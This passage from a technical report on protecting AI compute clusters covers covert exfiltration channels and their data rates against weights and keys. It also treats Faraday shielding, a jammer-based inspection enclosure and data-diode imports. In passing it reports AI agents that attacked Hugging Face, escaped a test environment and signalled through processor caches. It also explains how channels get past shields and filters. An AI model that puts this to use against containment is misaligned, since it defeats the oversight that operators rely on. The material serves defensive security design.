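| Sound through steel and water | 4 million bit/s | Across the layers | A break in the water column |
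| Sound through aluminium | 2 million bit/s | 50 mm | Air between racks, vibration isolation |
| Power line | Several million bit/s | Along the cable | Power filters |
| Sound through air | 800,000 bit/s | 0.7 m | Inspection, metal panels |
| Sound through air | 180,000 bit/s | 6 m | Inspection, metal panels |
| Magnetic field | 100 bit/s | Through 1 mm of aluminium | Inspection |

The experiments with sound in metal used clean, flat surfaces and a gel to improve contact, which a spy could not count on in a working data centre. MIRI also estimates that electrical signals could travel through the cooling water at hundreds of thousands of bits per second, but describes this as an unverified order-of-magnitude figure. A hidden network cable, such as an optical fibre less than a millimetre thick concealed inside a solid object, could carry far more than any of these channels.

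The threat from planted devices depends on who might plant them. *BeatCoin* (2018), which deals with stealing the keys of cryptocurrency wallets, treats channels that need extra hardware as less feasible. MIRI considers an international agreement under which inspectors monitor a data centre whose owner may be trying to cheat and can build in any hardware it likes. A developer guarding its own cluster falls between these cases. It has no reason to plant a device, but a supplier or an employee might install one for a foreign state, and the attackers that SL5 is meant to withstand have the money and patience to arrange this.

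### The weights and the key

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, each stored as an 8-bit number, take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Encryption keys are commonly 256 bits long. Dividing each size by the speed of the channel gives the time needed to send the weights or the key.

| Rate | One-terabyte model | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per hour (heat, at best) | About 114 million years | 32 hours |
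| 1 kbit/s | About 254 years | About a quarter of a second |
| 100 kbit/s | About 2.5 years | Under 3 milliseconds |
| 100 Gbit/s (a fast network link) | 80 seconds | Under 3 nanoseconds |

A 1 kbit/s channel is too slow for stealing a model's weights, and at 100 kbit/s the model would probably be obsolete before the transfer finished. Even at BitJabber's best rate, the transfer would take about ten months, and the receiver would have to stay almost touching the machine throughout.

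Smaller models are easier to steal, but MIRI calculates that even the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take over three years to leak at 5 kbit/s. It argues that inspectors could tolerate a leak of a few kilobits per second, which would make the defences much cheaper. That may be reasonable for MIRI's purpose of catching secret training and secret use of the chips, but it would not protect a cryptographic key, which takes about a twentieth of a second to send at 5 kbit/s.

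The calculation also assumes a single channel, and a cluster has many cables. MIRI counts 64 power cables for a unit of eight racks. Using the Shannon–Hartley formula, it puts their combined theoretical maximum at between 640 kbit/s and 4.3 Mbit/s even with commercial filters in place, because such filters typically let some low frequencies through. At the higher rate, one terabyte would take about three weeks to send. Nobody has demonstrated such a theft, but these figures are a reason not to dismiss power lines as too slow for stealing the weights, especially if someone has planted devices. The fastest result through steel, 17.4 Mbit/s, would move a terabyte in just over five days if the sender could sustain that rate and the receiver had some way to pass the data on.

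With unmodified hardware, the secrets at risk are short ones, such as encryption keys, login credentials and brief messages. A 3,000-character page describing a new training method is about 24,000 bits, which takes 24 seconds to send at 1 kbit/s.

Developers may move checkpoints between sites on encrypted disks or over encrypted lines, and a spy could copy the encrypted data in transit. The copy is useless without the key, but a channel of a few bits per second could deliver the key in a minute or two. A cap on outgoing speed does not prevent this, because the terabyte of weights never has to pass through the channel. The more practical protection is to keep keys inside tamper-resistant hardware that uses them without revealing them to the rest of the computer, so that a program on the cluster has no key to send.

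### Can isolated computers talk through heat?

While discussing the Hugging Face incident on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he was "not convinced" an air gap would be sufficient. He pointed to academic studies in which two air-gapped computers placed side by side communicated through changes in temperature. In the Gizmodo article *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He's Right*, Dellinger (2026) replied that there were more urgent things to worry about.

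Brown was probably referring to an experiment in *BitWhisper* (Guri et al., 2015) that used ordinary desktop computers in offices. With the machines touching, the receiving computer took three minutes to warm by one degree and 26 minutes to warm by four. At 30 to 35 centimetres apart, it never warmed by more than one degree, and beyond 40 centimetres it detected nothing. When the researchers moved the pair to the middle of a room, away from walls that would trap the warm air, the first degree took about 25 minutes.

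The heat channel carried one to eight bits per hour, so an eight-character password of 64 bits would take from eight hours to more than two and a half days. *BeatCoin* considers heat a less relevant option even for a 256-bit key because it is so slow. *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) notes that researchers have demonstrated few heat channels between computers.

So Brown was right that such communication is possible. The channel works in both directions, which is unusual, and in a demonstration one computer ordered its neighbour to aim and fire a toy rocket launcher. It also worked when the sending program ran inside a virtual machine, so a sandbox would not necessarily prevent it. But both computers were running software written for the purpose. An agent could use heat to reach the internet only if a cooperating machine with a connection stood within 40 centimetres, and an operator can prevent that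 by moving the machines further apart. (Dellinger converts the 40 centimetres to 1.3 inches, but it is about 16 inches.) A data centre's powerful cooling would probably weaken the signal further, although nobody seems to have measured this.

Dellinger makes two further objections. The first is that the computers in the experiment were already infected with malicious software. This objection is weaker against an AI agent, which could write the necessary program itself if it controlled the machine. The second, a reasonable one, is that it makes little sense to worry about heat before taking a simpler precaution that OpenAI had neglected. Brown said on the same podcast that the company had not been running chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another program reads the model's written reasoning, on the models that attacked Hugging Face. He said the monitoring "would have just immediately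 shut it down".

Brown argued more broadly that a developer should not rely on one technique, since any technique can fail, and Dellinger accepts this. Heat is a weak example because it is the slowest channel anyone has measured. Radio from unmodified computers has carried data more than a hundred million times as fast. In OpenAI's own tests, agents communicated by manipulating a processor's cache (fast memory inside the chip). This requires shared hardware but no receiver in the next room.

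## Shielding a GPU cluster

Radio is the fastest channel researchers have demonstrated between unmodified computers, and a closed metal box stops it. A box around a cluster is harder to build than one around a desktop computer because electricity, cooling, optical fibre and repair staff all have to pass through the metal.

### How a metal wall stops a field

A radio wave that hits a metal sheet pushes the free electrons in the metal back and forth. The moving electrons give off their own wave, which cancels most of the original wave inside the metal and travels back towards the source as a reflection. At 1 GHz, reflection alone weakens a wave from a distant transmitter by about 70 decibels (dB) on its way through a steel sheet. Every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, so 70 dB leaves one ten-millionth of the original power.

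The metal absorbs most of what gets past the surface. The field drives currents in the sheet, and the metal's resistance turns their energy into heat, so the field shrinks by the same fraction over each equal step of depth. The skin depth is the distance over which its strength falls to about 37 percent:

δ = √(2ρ/ωμ)

Here ρ is the metal's resistivity, ω is the frequency multiplied by 2π, and μ is the magnetic permeability, which measures how strongly the metal concentrates a magnetic field. Each skin depth of metal absorbs about 8.7 dB. The skin depth shrinks as frequency rises, so the same sheet absorbs more at higher frequencies.

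MIRI calculates how well mild steel would block BitJabber, the fastest of the radio attacks, which used a frequency of 800 MHz. At that frequency, the skin depth of mild steel is about 0.007 mm, so a 1 mm sheet is about 140 skin depths thick and should absorb about 1,200 dB, far more than any instrument could measure.

The same sheet does little against low-frequency fields. The figures below come from applying the formula to steel with a resistivity of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ ohm-metres and a permeability 200 times that of air. At 800 MHz, steel has lost most of its magnetic response, so the last row uses the permeability of air. Actual values vary a good deal between steels.

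| Frequency | Skin depth | Absorption in 1 mm of steel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | 4.4 mm | 2 dB |
| 100 Hz | 1.4 mm | 6 dB |
| 1 kHz | 0.44 mm | 20 dB |
| 10 kHz | 0.14 mm | 63 dB |
| 800 MHz | 0.007 mm | About 1,200 dB |

Metal also reflects slowly changing magnetic fields poorly close to a machine, because the fields there come with very little electric field. This is why the magnetic channels still work through a Faraday cage. MIRI cites one that carried 5 bits per second out of a shielded bag to a receiver 12.5 cm away.

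Keeping receivers farther away usually costs less than using thicker steel. The magnetic field of a small source falls with the cube of the distance, so increasing a receiver's distance from one metre to two weakens the signal by 18 dB, almost as much as a millimetre of steel does at 1 kHz.

### Why openings decide the result

Buyers and builders of shielded rooms work with attenuation figures of roughly 50 to 100 dB. The reasoning above implies that a thin steel box should let out almost no radio-frequency signal, but in practice the signal leaks through the openings.

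A slot in the wall forces the currents in the metal to flow around it, and this makes the slot radiate like an antenna. What matters most is the length of the slot. A crack as thin as a coat of paint can leak badly if it is long. For a slot of length L and a wave of wavelength λ, a common approximation of the remaining shielding is:

S ≈ 20 log₁₀(λ/2L)

At 1 GHz, where the wavelength is 30 cm, a slot 1.5 cm long limits the shielding to about 20 dB, so one percent of the power gets through however thick the steel is. At 10 GHz the same slot is half a wavelength long and leaves no shielding. Keeping 60 dB at 1 GHz would require every slot to be no longer than 0.15 mm, so the metal has to be practically continuous.

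### Doors, vents, cables and pipes

NAVFAC's *TEMPEST [Demountable] [Transportable] [Modular] Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026) is a US armed forces template for contracts to build secure rooms. NAVFAC is the US Navy's construction command. The template covers bolted rooms of less than 50 square metres, much smaller than a data hall, but larger rooms need the same kinds of opening.

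The first concern is the seams between wall panels. If two panels touched only at screws 75 mm apart, each gap between screws would act as a 75 mm slot and leave about 6 dB of shielding at 1 GHz. NAVFAC therefore has installers clamp the panel edges between steel channels that overlap the metal by at least 16 mm, strip any paint from the mating surfaces, and tighten every screw to the same torque. Welding the panels together removes the gaps, but the room can't be taken apart afterward.

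A door is a seam that people open and close all day. NAVFAC requires at least one row of "finger stock", springy copper-beryllium strips that press against the whole frame. Under the template, designers must consult NAVFAC's specialists before accepting a door tested for fewer than 50,000 openings. A door opened 140 times a day would reach that number in about a year.

Air needs a large opening, so builders divide it into many narrow tubes. A metal tube carries only waves short enough to fit across it. For a square tube of width a, the lowest frequency that gets through, the cutoff, is c/2a, where c is the speed of light. A cell 3 mm wide has its cutoff at 50 GHz. Any lower frequency dies away inside the tube, and well below the cutoff the loss is:

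A ≈ 27.3 × d/a decibels

A cell with a depth d of 12 mm is four times as deep as it is wide, which gives about 109 dB of loss. The loss falls slightly as the frequency rises and is still about 102 dB at 18 GHz. A vent contains thousands of these cells in a honeycomb, and their leaks add up, so a whole panel shields somewhat less well than a single cell.

ETS-Lindgren's *EMI/RFI Shielded Waveguide Air Vents* (2012) lists such panels in brass or steel, with cells of 3.175 and 4.76 mm and the honeycomb soldered into one piece. The 12 mm cell would fail NAVFAC's general rule, though, which requires tubes through the shield to be at least five times as long as their diagonal width. A square cell 3 mm wide would need to be about 21 mm deep.

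Running a wire through one of these tubes defeats the shielding, because the tube then works like a coaxial cable and carries every frequency, including those far below the cutoff.

Power cables are conductors, so they need electrical filters instead. A filter lets the 50 or 60 Hz supply through and blocks higher frequencies. In *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres*, Currie (2023) considers leakage through cables more serious than radiation through the air, because a wire can carry a signal efficiently far beyond the building. Currie is a director of a company that makes filters, but MIRI also puts power lines among the first channels to close.

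Ordinary filters in commercial equipment work up to about 30 MHz and fail well before the gigahertz range. For a building's mains supply, Currie gives an industry benchmark of 100 dB of attenuation from 10 kHz to 10 GHz. Signals below 10 kHz may still get through, and MIRI used that narrow band to calculate its worst case for power lines. Filters also take up space, waste some power as heat and leak small currents to earth. Builders often install them deep in the structure, where staff cannot easily inspect or replace them.

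A metal coolant pipe can serve as its own barrier if it is long enough for its width. NAVFAC requires the length to be at least five times the diameter, with metal pipe walls and couplings throughout and a continuous weld where the pipe meets the shield wall. Pipes wider than 100 mm may need an insert to reach that ratio. Just outside the shield, a section of plastic or other insulator at least 15 cm long stops the pipe from carrying currents away.

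Water makes the pipe a worse barrier, because radio waves travel about nine times more slowly in it than in air, which lowers the cutoff frequency by the same factor. A 50 mm pipe blocks signals below about 3.5 GHz when empty, but only those below about 0.4 GHz when full. BitJabber's 800 MHz signal could therefore enter a full pipe, although the water would absorb part of it. For more certainty, a designer could split the flow among 10 mm tubes, which block signals below about 2 GHz even when full.

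Optical fibre is the easiest thing to bring through the wall because glass does not conduct. High Frequency Electronics (2010) suggests passing it through a small piece of honeycomb. The cable must not contain metal strengthening wires, though many cables do. The shield does not block the data the fibre carries, so a Faraday cage with an ordinary network fibre running through it is still connected to the network.

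### The telescope computers in the Australian outback

The Square Kilometre Array Observatory (SKAO), an intergovernmental organisation, is building a radio telescope in Western Australia to detect very faint signals from space. The telescope needs an on-site computer centre, whose stray radio waves would drown out those signals. SKAO's solution to this interference is probably the closest public precedent for a shielded GPU cluster.

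The building has a floor area of 1,500 square metres and space for 140 racks, which will draw about 1.2 megawatts, according to SKAO's *Contact* (2026). The whole building is a Faraday cage, and the room with the racks is a second cage inside it. RLB's *How the SKA is turning a $3 billion build into a window* describes the structure as fully welded steel. Contractors assembled it from modules that are each more than twice the size of a shipping container (Schinckel, *SKA-Low construction update*, 2025).

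People enter through two shielded doors with a small chamber between them, and must close the first before opening the second. Filters remove interference from the power cables. Water, air and 86,000 optical fibres pass through narrow metal tubes, some of them in honeycomb panels. SKAO explained in March 2026 that the toilets are outside the shield because interference could otherwise escape through the sewer.

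SKAO gives each layer 80 dB of shielding, a reduction by a factor of 100 million. The magazine's wording, "one ten-millionth", would correspond to 70 dB. Two perfect 80 dB layers would add up to 160 dB. Even if the real total is lower, the second layer still protects the antennas if a door seal in the first wears out.

Abeywickrema, Allen and colleagues (2013) describe an earlier control building at the same observatory, which also has an inner and an outer chamber and takes in chilled water through filtered pipes. The processing building for SKAO's South African telescope is shielded too, according to the organisation's *Central Processing Facilities*.

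SKAO's shielding was built to protect telescopes from interference, however, whereas a developer would use shielding to protect secrets. SKAO chose tubes that leak only at frequencies the site's telescopes do not observe, and a spy could listen on those frequencies. The building also sends its results to Perth by fibre, so it is shielded but not air-gapped.

### What dense racks make harder

The SKA building averages less than 9 kilowatts per rack. One of Nvidia's current 72-GPU racks draws more than 100 kilowatts. Ten of them would use about as much power as the entire telescope centre, and everything that passes through the centre's walls would have to pass through the walls of a much smaller enclosure.

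Cooling a 100-kilowatt rack with air alone takes about 5.6 cubic metres of air per second if the air warms by 15 degrees. NAVFAC sets its limit on a vent's air resistance at an air speed of 3 metres per second. At that speed, the intake and the exhaust each need nearly two square metres of honeycomb. If water carries off 85 of the 100 kilowatts, each vent can shrink to about 0.3 square metres, but the water pipes must pass through the shield, and the water lowers their cutoff frequency.

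Power is harder, because a unit of eight such racks needs about a megawatt, or some 1,200 amps on each phase of a 480-volt supply. The filters in NAVFAC's template are rated at 60 or 100 amps, so each phase would need at least twelve of the 100-amp filters. Currie's company makes filters for up to 4,800 amps, enough for about four of these units, but a cluster of several hundred megawatts would still need hundreds of them.

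MIRI notes that some enclosures built to a US specification already provide 100 dB of attenuation between 100 MHz and 10 GHz, but expects that the airflow, heavy cables and many fibres would complicate matching this around AI racks. Repairs are also difficult, because a single-door enclosure stops shielding the running machines whenever technicians open it to replace faulty parts.

### How much to enclose

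A developer can put the metal around a single rack, a group of racks, a room or a whole building.

| Enclosure | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| One rack | Stops racks from signalling to each other; a repair exposes only one rack | Every cable, pipe and fibre bundle needs its own way through the metal |
| Group of racks | Fast internal links stay inside; can be added to an existing hall | Racks inside can signal to each other unless metal sheets separate them |
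| Room | Space for a two-door entrance and for staff terminals; fewer openings per rack | Long seams; roof columns pass through the shield; hard to add later |
| Building | Cooling plant and offices can be inside; outsiders stay further away | The most metal to weld, test and maintain |

The choice between shielding one rack and shielding a group depends more on the number of openings than on the amount of metal. MIRI's enclosure for eight racks needs 68 square metres of sheet, or 8.5 per rack, and a box around one rack would take about the same. *EMP Protection Resilience Guidelines* (2019), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA on damage from electromagnetic pulses, suggests that shielding a rack, room or facility can be cheaper than hardening many separate cables. The same reasoning probably favours larger enclosures here.

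The choice also depends on where the attacker's receiver might be. Shielded racks protect against a receiver inside the room, such as an infected laptop or a hidden device, but a shielded room does not. For a new cluster, a shielded room with a strict ban on other electronics seems the most practical arrangement, because the racks exchange huge amounts of data during training and technicians need to reach them. In an existing hall, shielding groups of racks is more realistic, because nobody can weld a new floor under running machines.

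### What the public standards ask for

The *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* section of the SL5 Standard adapts ICD 705, a US intelligence directive that covers the whole facility, to AI data centres. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that also muffles speech. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must stay shut and block radio signals and light. Every duct and pipe must preserve the barrier, and dedicated power equipment must prevent anyone from inferring the machines' activity from the power line.

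The section also requires radio shielding, built in from the start as far as possible, and cites a US TEMPEST guideline for it, but gives no figure in decibels. Military practice is more selective. NAVFAC tells designers to consult a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, an official who judges which countermeasures a site needs, because designers who don't may pay for unnecessary protection or leave out measures the site needs.

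Many TEMPEST limits are secret. NAVFAC warns that even a contract document can become classified if it combines a project's location with its shielding figures. The template names NSA 94-106, an NSA specification for shielded enclosures, but mainly as the test method.

The following table sets NAVFAC's default figures beside those that MIRI, SKAO and CISA give for other kinds of enclosure.

| Enclosure | Shielding | Frequencies |
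|---|---|---|
| Small bolted TEMPEST room, radio waves and electric fields | 60 dB | 1 kHz to 18 GHz |
| The same room, magnetic fields | 20 dB, rising to 50 dB | 10 kHz to 10 MHz |
| Some rooms designed to meet NSA 94-106 | 100 dB | 100 MHz to 10 GHz |
| SKA building, each layer | 80 dB | Not stated |
| Protection against electromagnetic pulses | At least 30 dB | Up to 10 GHz |

None of these figures covers magnetic fields below 10 kHz, where the channels that penetrate Faraday cages operate. A room that fully meets NAVFAC's template can therefore still leak a few bits per second to a receiver close to the wall.

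A private developer has no general duty to meet any of these standards. In Britain, the two government bodies that advise on shielding do not require it for commercial data centres and leave the decision to a risk assessment, according to West's *Beyond Firewalls*, a white paper from a company that sells shielding. Large shielded buildings in the United States come under a separate specification, which the armed forces replaced in May 2026 (WBDG, 2026).

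### Testing and upkeep

In the basic test, engineers measure the signal between a transmitter and a receiver with nothing between them, then measure it again with the wall in place. The difference in decibels is the shielding effectiveness. Engineers repeat the test at many frequencies and points, and pay most attention to doors, vents and corners. Krieger Specialty Products' *Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielding Principles* (2015), a guide from a maker of shielded doors, lists IEEE 299 as the standard civilian method.

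NAVFAC has an independent laboratory test the bare shell before the finishes are added, because a leak behind a finished wall is expensive to reach. Technicians can also look for leaking seams by driving a current through the outside of the shell and moving a probe along the joints inside. Once the builders have repaired the leaks and added the finishes, the laboratory tests again at the lowest and highest frequencies. The contractor must also guarantee the result with all the pipes, cables and vents installed and working, since the shell shields better without them. SKAO also planned a final shielding test before it took over its building.

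A shield gets worse with use, even if it passes its first test. The door's contact fingers bend and collect dirt, joints corrode, and people drill holes for cables. NAVFAC requires the contractor to supply a maintenance schedule, two years' worth of door parts, and twice as many spare gaskets as are installed. The vents must carry a five-year guarantee, and the filter elements a guarantee of about one year. When plumbers open an oversized pipe, they must fit a metal cover over it until they close it again.

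Operators could check the shield much more often than these contracts provide for. In MIRI's scheme, an inspector switches on a transmitter inside the enclosure and measures what leaks out. A cluster's owner could permanently leave a transmitter inside and a receiver outside, and would then know within minutes if a door seal failed.

### A cheaper design with a jammer inside

MIRI's May 2026 design combines an imperfectly shielded enclosure with radio noise. It is meant for treaty inspections, where inspectors have put monitors on a data centre's network fibres and want to be sure that the owner cannot send data around them. The owner loses everything if an inspector catches it cheating once.

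The inspectors can tolerate a leak of a few kilobits per second, which is too slow for secret training across machines, so the whole enclosure doesn't need 100 dB of shielding. The hidden signal only has to be far enough below the noise to keep the leak that slow. If the target is 62 dB below the noise, as in MIRI's example of a gigahertz-wide channel, a box might provide 30 dB and a jammer the other 32.

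The box is a sheet-metal enclosure around eight Nvidia racks, with metal on at least five sides and more sheets between the racks. Cables, water and air pass through ducts with two right-angled bends. A jammer inside fills the radio band with noise, and the box keeps that noise from causing interference outside. MIRI expects the jammer to be harmless to the electronics, but this would need to be confirmed on real machines.

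An antenna behind the jammer monitors for hidden transmissions, but it also picks up the jammer's noise. To reduce this interference, the jammer can switch off for brief, unpredictable moments, or the receiver can be given the exact noise pattern to subtract. Engineers have used subtraction to suppress the noise by 39 dB with ordinary radio equipment. A hidden transmitter must then be too weak for the antenna to detect, yet strong enough to be received through noise that its owner cannot predict.

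Filters and noise on the power cables should limit the data that can leak through each cable to some tens of bits per second. The cooling water falls through open air into a transparent tank, which breaks the path for sound and exposes any cable hidden in the pipe. Transceivers under the inspectors' control convert the light in each outgoing fibre to an electrical signal and back, so no light from the owner's equipment leaves the box. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills up from a tunnel.

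MIRI estimates that the shielding parts for eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' price at $4 million each. The raw steel sheet costs only $310 to $445. Power filters are probably the largest expense and the least certain, because manufacturers now make them mostly by hand and to order. The low end of the estimate assumes mass production for data centres worldwide.

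The estimate comes from a three-week study, and nobody has built the design. MIRI expects that governments would want a prototype, tested by a team of attackers, before they relied on the design. The estimate also leaves out guards and inspections, which could cost far more than the parts. Taking apart ten randomly chosen machines would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one hidden device if one machine in ten contained one, but under a 10 percent chance if one in a hundred did. Destroying ten racks in the process would cost $40 million, as much as the parts for more than 260 of the eight-rack units at the high estimate.

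A developer protecting its own cluster could use the same box, jammer and listening antenna, but it faces a different adversary. A foreign intelligence service that steals a key keeps it even after someone discovers the theft, so the developer would need a tighter shield, tamper-resistant hardware for its keys, or both.

### What a certified room costs

There seem to be no public prices for certified shielded rooms large enough to hold a cluster. Infrastructure Pipeline's *Square Kilometre Array Low Frequency Telescope* lists a $200 million contract with the builder Ventia that includes the SKA building, but it gives no separate price for the shield. The contract also covers a set of smaller processing buildings, and power and fibre networks across a large stretch of outback.

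A certified room would cost more than the parts in MIRI's estimate, because it needs welders, tested doors, independent measurements and filters at today's prices. Even at ten times MIRI's upper estimate, the shielding would cost $1.5 million for eight racks, less than 5 percent of the cost of the racks. If that is roughly right, a developer might lose more money from idle chips during tests and repairs than it spends on the shield.

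## Bringing data in through a one-way path

A cluster in a sealed steel room still needs new training data, software and security patches. If the operator has removed every cable to the outside, people have to carry these in on discs, tapes or drives. The alternative is a data diode that lets data flow only inwards. Either way, staff and software check the data at a controlled transfer station before it crosses the boundary.

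Governments have long used one-way paths to move files into classified networks, and several publish their rules for doing so. The rules suit office documents better than the huge collections of text and web pages that an AI developer would import, but most of the steps still apply.

### One import from request to use

A researcher who wants a collection of text from an outside supplier would file a request naming the collection, its source, its purpose and the machines that will use it, and a second person would approve it. *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026), part of the security manual of the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency, makes people accountable for every transfer they perform. Ideally, a log shows who authorised the transfer, what moved, where, when, why and how. If an AI agent inside the cluster writes the request, the request is also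 an outgoing message and needs the checks for outgoing data.

A connected computer then downloads the collection into a separate staging area, as in the SL5 design. Staff verify any supplier signatures at this point, because later steps alter the files and make the signatures useless.

The next step is to scan the files. The Australian Signals Directorate requires a search for malicious software and for active content, meaning code inside a document that can run when someone opens it, such as a spreadsheet macro. Files that fail go into quarantine until someone reviews them. Logiq, a consultancy, adds that a file may attack the program that opens it or arrive in an unexpected format. The scanner opens files too, and Everfox, which sells transfer equipment, warns that an attacker could exploit a flaw in a checker to take control of it and reach parts of the network from there. The operator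 should therefore be able to erase and rebuild the scanning machines after each batch.

Converting a file to a simpler format can remove threats that the scanner misses. *Data Import and Export* (2025), from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, says that conversion "can effectively destroy most malicious active content". It recommends conversion for classified systems and requires a filter built for the purpose. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* describes the same idea as "transform and verify", a phrase it takes from the import pattern of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Software transforms the file, and a separate chip with circuits configured for this one task verifies the result.

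The converter and verifier are separate because the converter has to read complicated and possibly hostile files, which an attacker could use to take it over. The verifier only has to read the simple format. For plain text, it could check that every byte is a permitted character and that each record matches its declared length. A hijacked converter could still send false text, but the verifier would block a malformed file designed to crash a program inside.

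Conversion works well for training text, which loses little when the software strips out layout and scripts. It works less well for saved websites that a model is supposed to click through. It would break a software package, so for packages the station has to rely on the publisher's signature, tests on an isolated machine and, where possible, building the program from source code that someone has read.

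The station then computes a hash, or checksum, of each file and signs the list of hashes with its key. A receiving machine inside recomputes the hashes and rejects any file that doesn't match. Someone who swaps a disc on the way would need the signing key to get past this check. The signature proves only that the station approved the file, so it offers no protection if the station approved something harmful.

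Once the files pass, the receiving machine can scan them again, preferably with a different product, and copy them to the training store. The Australian Signals Directorate requires transfer logs for SECRET and TOP SECRET systems to be fully verified at least monthly. A cluster's operator could do this daily with little effort by sending the outside log in with the data and having a program compare it with the inside log. The operator shreds any disc used for the transfer.

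### Official templates in transition

The NCSC is phasing out the British pattern, so a developer designing a transfer station in 2026 cannot simply copy it. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the NCSC now describes a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones with different levels of trust. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), a law firm's bulletin from May, reports that there are six new design principles and that the template patterns are still to come.

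NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) says that one appliance between two networks cannot eliminate the risk. It assumes that attackers can find or buy unknown flaws and chain several together. That description also fits the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment, so the guidance seems relevant to AI clusters even though the NCSC wrote it for organisations facing targeted attacks from outside.

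The United States has tightened its rules for one-way transfer equipment through its Raise the Bar programme. In *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*, Owl Cyber Defense, itself a supplier, expects the new designs to provide greater assurance but also to affect cost, performance and working procedures, and to reduce the number of suppliers. The US catalogue NIST SP 800-53 lists hardware that enforces one-way flow as a means of controlling information. NIST cautions, in text that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in the SL5 Standard, that ordinary commercial products generally lack the more advanced filtering. A developer should therefore expect to order specialised equipment early.

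### How a data diode works

A data diode has two circuits, one that can only send and one that can only receive, as Owl Cyber Defense's *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks* explains. In an optical diode, the outer half has a light source, the inner half has a light sensor, and a single fibre joins them. The inner half has nothing that can send light back, so no program inside the cluster can reverse the flow. An attacker who takes over a firewall can change its rules, but reversing a diode would require opening the box and adding parts.

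A data diode's hardware should be checked for return paths before anyone relies on it. DZone's *using data diodes for one way information transfer* notes that some devices use RS-232, an old serial cable standard whose control lines could carry data back to the source. The diode's two halves should also have separate power supplies, since a shared one could become a slow covert channel.

Ordinary file transfer fails across a diode because it relies on replies. Most internet traffic uses the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), in which the sender first asks the other computer to open a connection and waits for an answer. Across a diode, no answer comes back, so the sender retries a few times and gives up. Even if the connection were open, TCP limits how much data the sender can transmit without acknowledgement. The sender would reach that limit, wait, resend the same data and eventually stop.

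A data diode blocks the replies that TCP needs, so diode makers put a server on each side. The outer server accepts the file over TCP and sends the expected replies itself. It then sends the contents across the diode using the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which needs no replies. BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* describes how the company's product numbers these UDP packets so that the far side can rebuild the original. The inner server then opens a new connection to the machine that needs the file.

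Arbit, a Danish manufacturer, lists e-mail, shared folders, time signals and web requests among the traffic its 10-gigabit diode can handle. The response to a web request cannot return through the diode, so users cannot browse the web through it.

The two servers also add some protection, because the outer server ends the original connection and forwards only the contents. An attack hidden in the connection's control data should therefore not get past that server. This is presumably why the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) lists "network protocol termination" alongside one-way flow as a function of diodes. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) calls this a "protocol break" and recommends separate paths for imports and exports.

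However, the replies can mislead staff, because the source computer reports a successful delivery as soon as the outer server has the file, even if part of it is later lost crossing the one-way path.

### Making up for the missing replies

Packet loss over a short fibre usually happens because the receiving computer falls behind, and rarely in the fibre itself. *packetloss explained*, a guide from an open-source diode project, describes how incoming packets wait in a queue and how the operating system discards new ones when the queue is full. Over TCP, the receiver would slow the sender down or request the missing packets again, but it can't do either across a diode because it can't send anything back.

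Even a tiny packet loss rate matters for large imports. A 50-terabyte import takes about 33 billion packets of 1,500 bytes. If one packet in a million disappears, the transfer loses about 33,000, and thousands of files could fail the hash check.

The simplest remedy is to send everything twice, which doubles the transmission time. If p is the chance of losing a packet and losses are independent, the chance of losing both copies is p². When p is one in a million, the expected number of missing packets falls from 33,000 to about 0.03, so there is roughly a 3 percent chance that anything is missing.

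Error correction achieves more with less extra data. Take three packets, A, B and C. The sender computes a fourth packet from them:

P = A ⊕ B ⊕ C

The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or". Each bit of P is 1 if an odd number of the corresponding bits in A, B and C are 1, and otherwise it is 0. If B disappears, the receiver can rebuild it from the others:

B = A ⊕ C ⊕ P

This scheme repairs one loss in every group of four packets. Stronger codes, such as Reed–Solomon, can add 10 repair packets to every 100 data packets and recover all the data even if any 10 of the 110 are lost. This makes the transfer 10 percent longer.

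Real packet losses tend to come in bursts, which breaks the assumption that they are independent. A 10 Gbit/s link delivers about 830,000 packets a second. If the receiver stalls for a tenth of a second with no room in its queue, it loses about 83,000 packets in a row, including entire groups along with their repair packets. The sender can avoid losing entire groups by spreading each one over time. If it spaces a group's 110 packets over two seconds, the same stall removes only five or six of them, which the code can recover.

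No code helps if the receiver is too slow. At 10 Gbit/s, 1.25 gigabytes arrive every second. If the disks can write only one gigabyte per second, the backlog grows by 250 megabytes a second and fills a 64-gigabyte memory in just over four minutes, but a 50-terabyte import takes hours. *packetloss explained* likewise notes that larger queues help only with short bursts, and suggests sending more slowly or writing to faster disks.

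A few files may still fail. The receiver cannot send a list of them back through the diode, so the operator can either resend the whole set on a schedule or have someone carry the list out, which counts as an outgoing transfer. Operators also need to plan for equipment faults. BAE Systems offers a standby system that takes over in under six seconds, but at 10 Gbit/s up to 7.5 gigabytes could be lost in that time unless the sender resends the data.

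### Discs, tapes and drives

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for media* (2026) strongly encourages using write-once media to carry data between systems with different security levels. It gives the example of a non-rewritable compact disc that has been "finalised", or closed to further recording. The main purpose is to stop data from travelling back. A computer inside the air gap can read the disc but cannot write to it, so malware on that computer cannot use the disc to carry secrets out.

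Write-once discs have limited capacity. The largest common ones hold 100 gigabytes, and a typical drive takes about an hour and a half to fill one.

Write-once tape holds far more. A cartridge of LTO-9, the ninth generation of the standard backup tape format, nominally stores 18 terabytes uncompressed, and a full-size drive writes up to 400 megabytes per second. LTO-10 cartridges hold 30 terabytes or more, and drives write to them at about the same speed.

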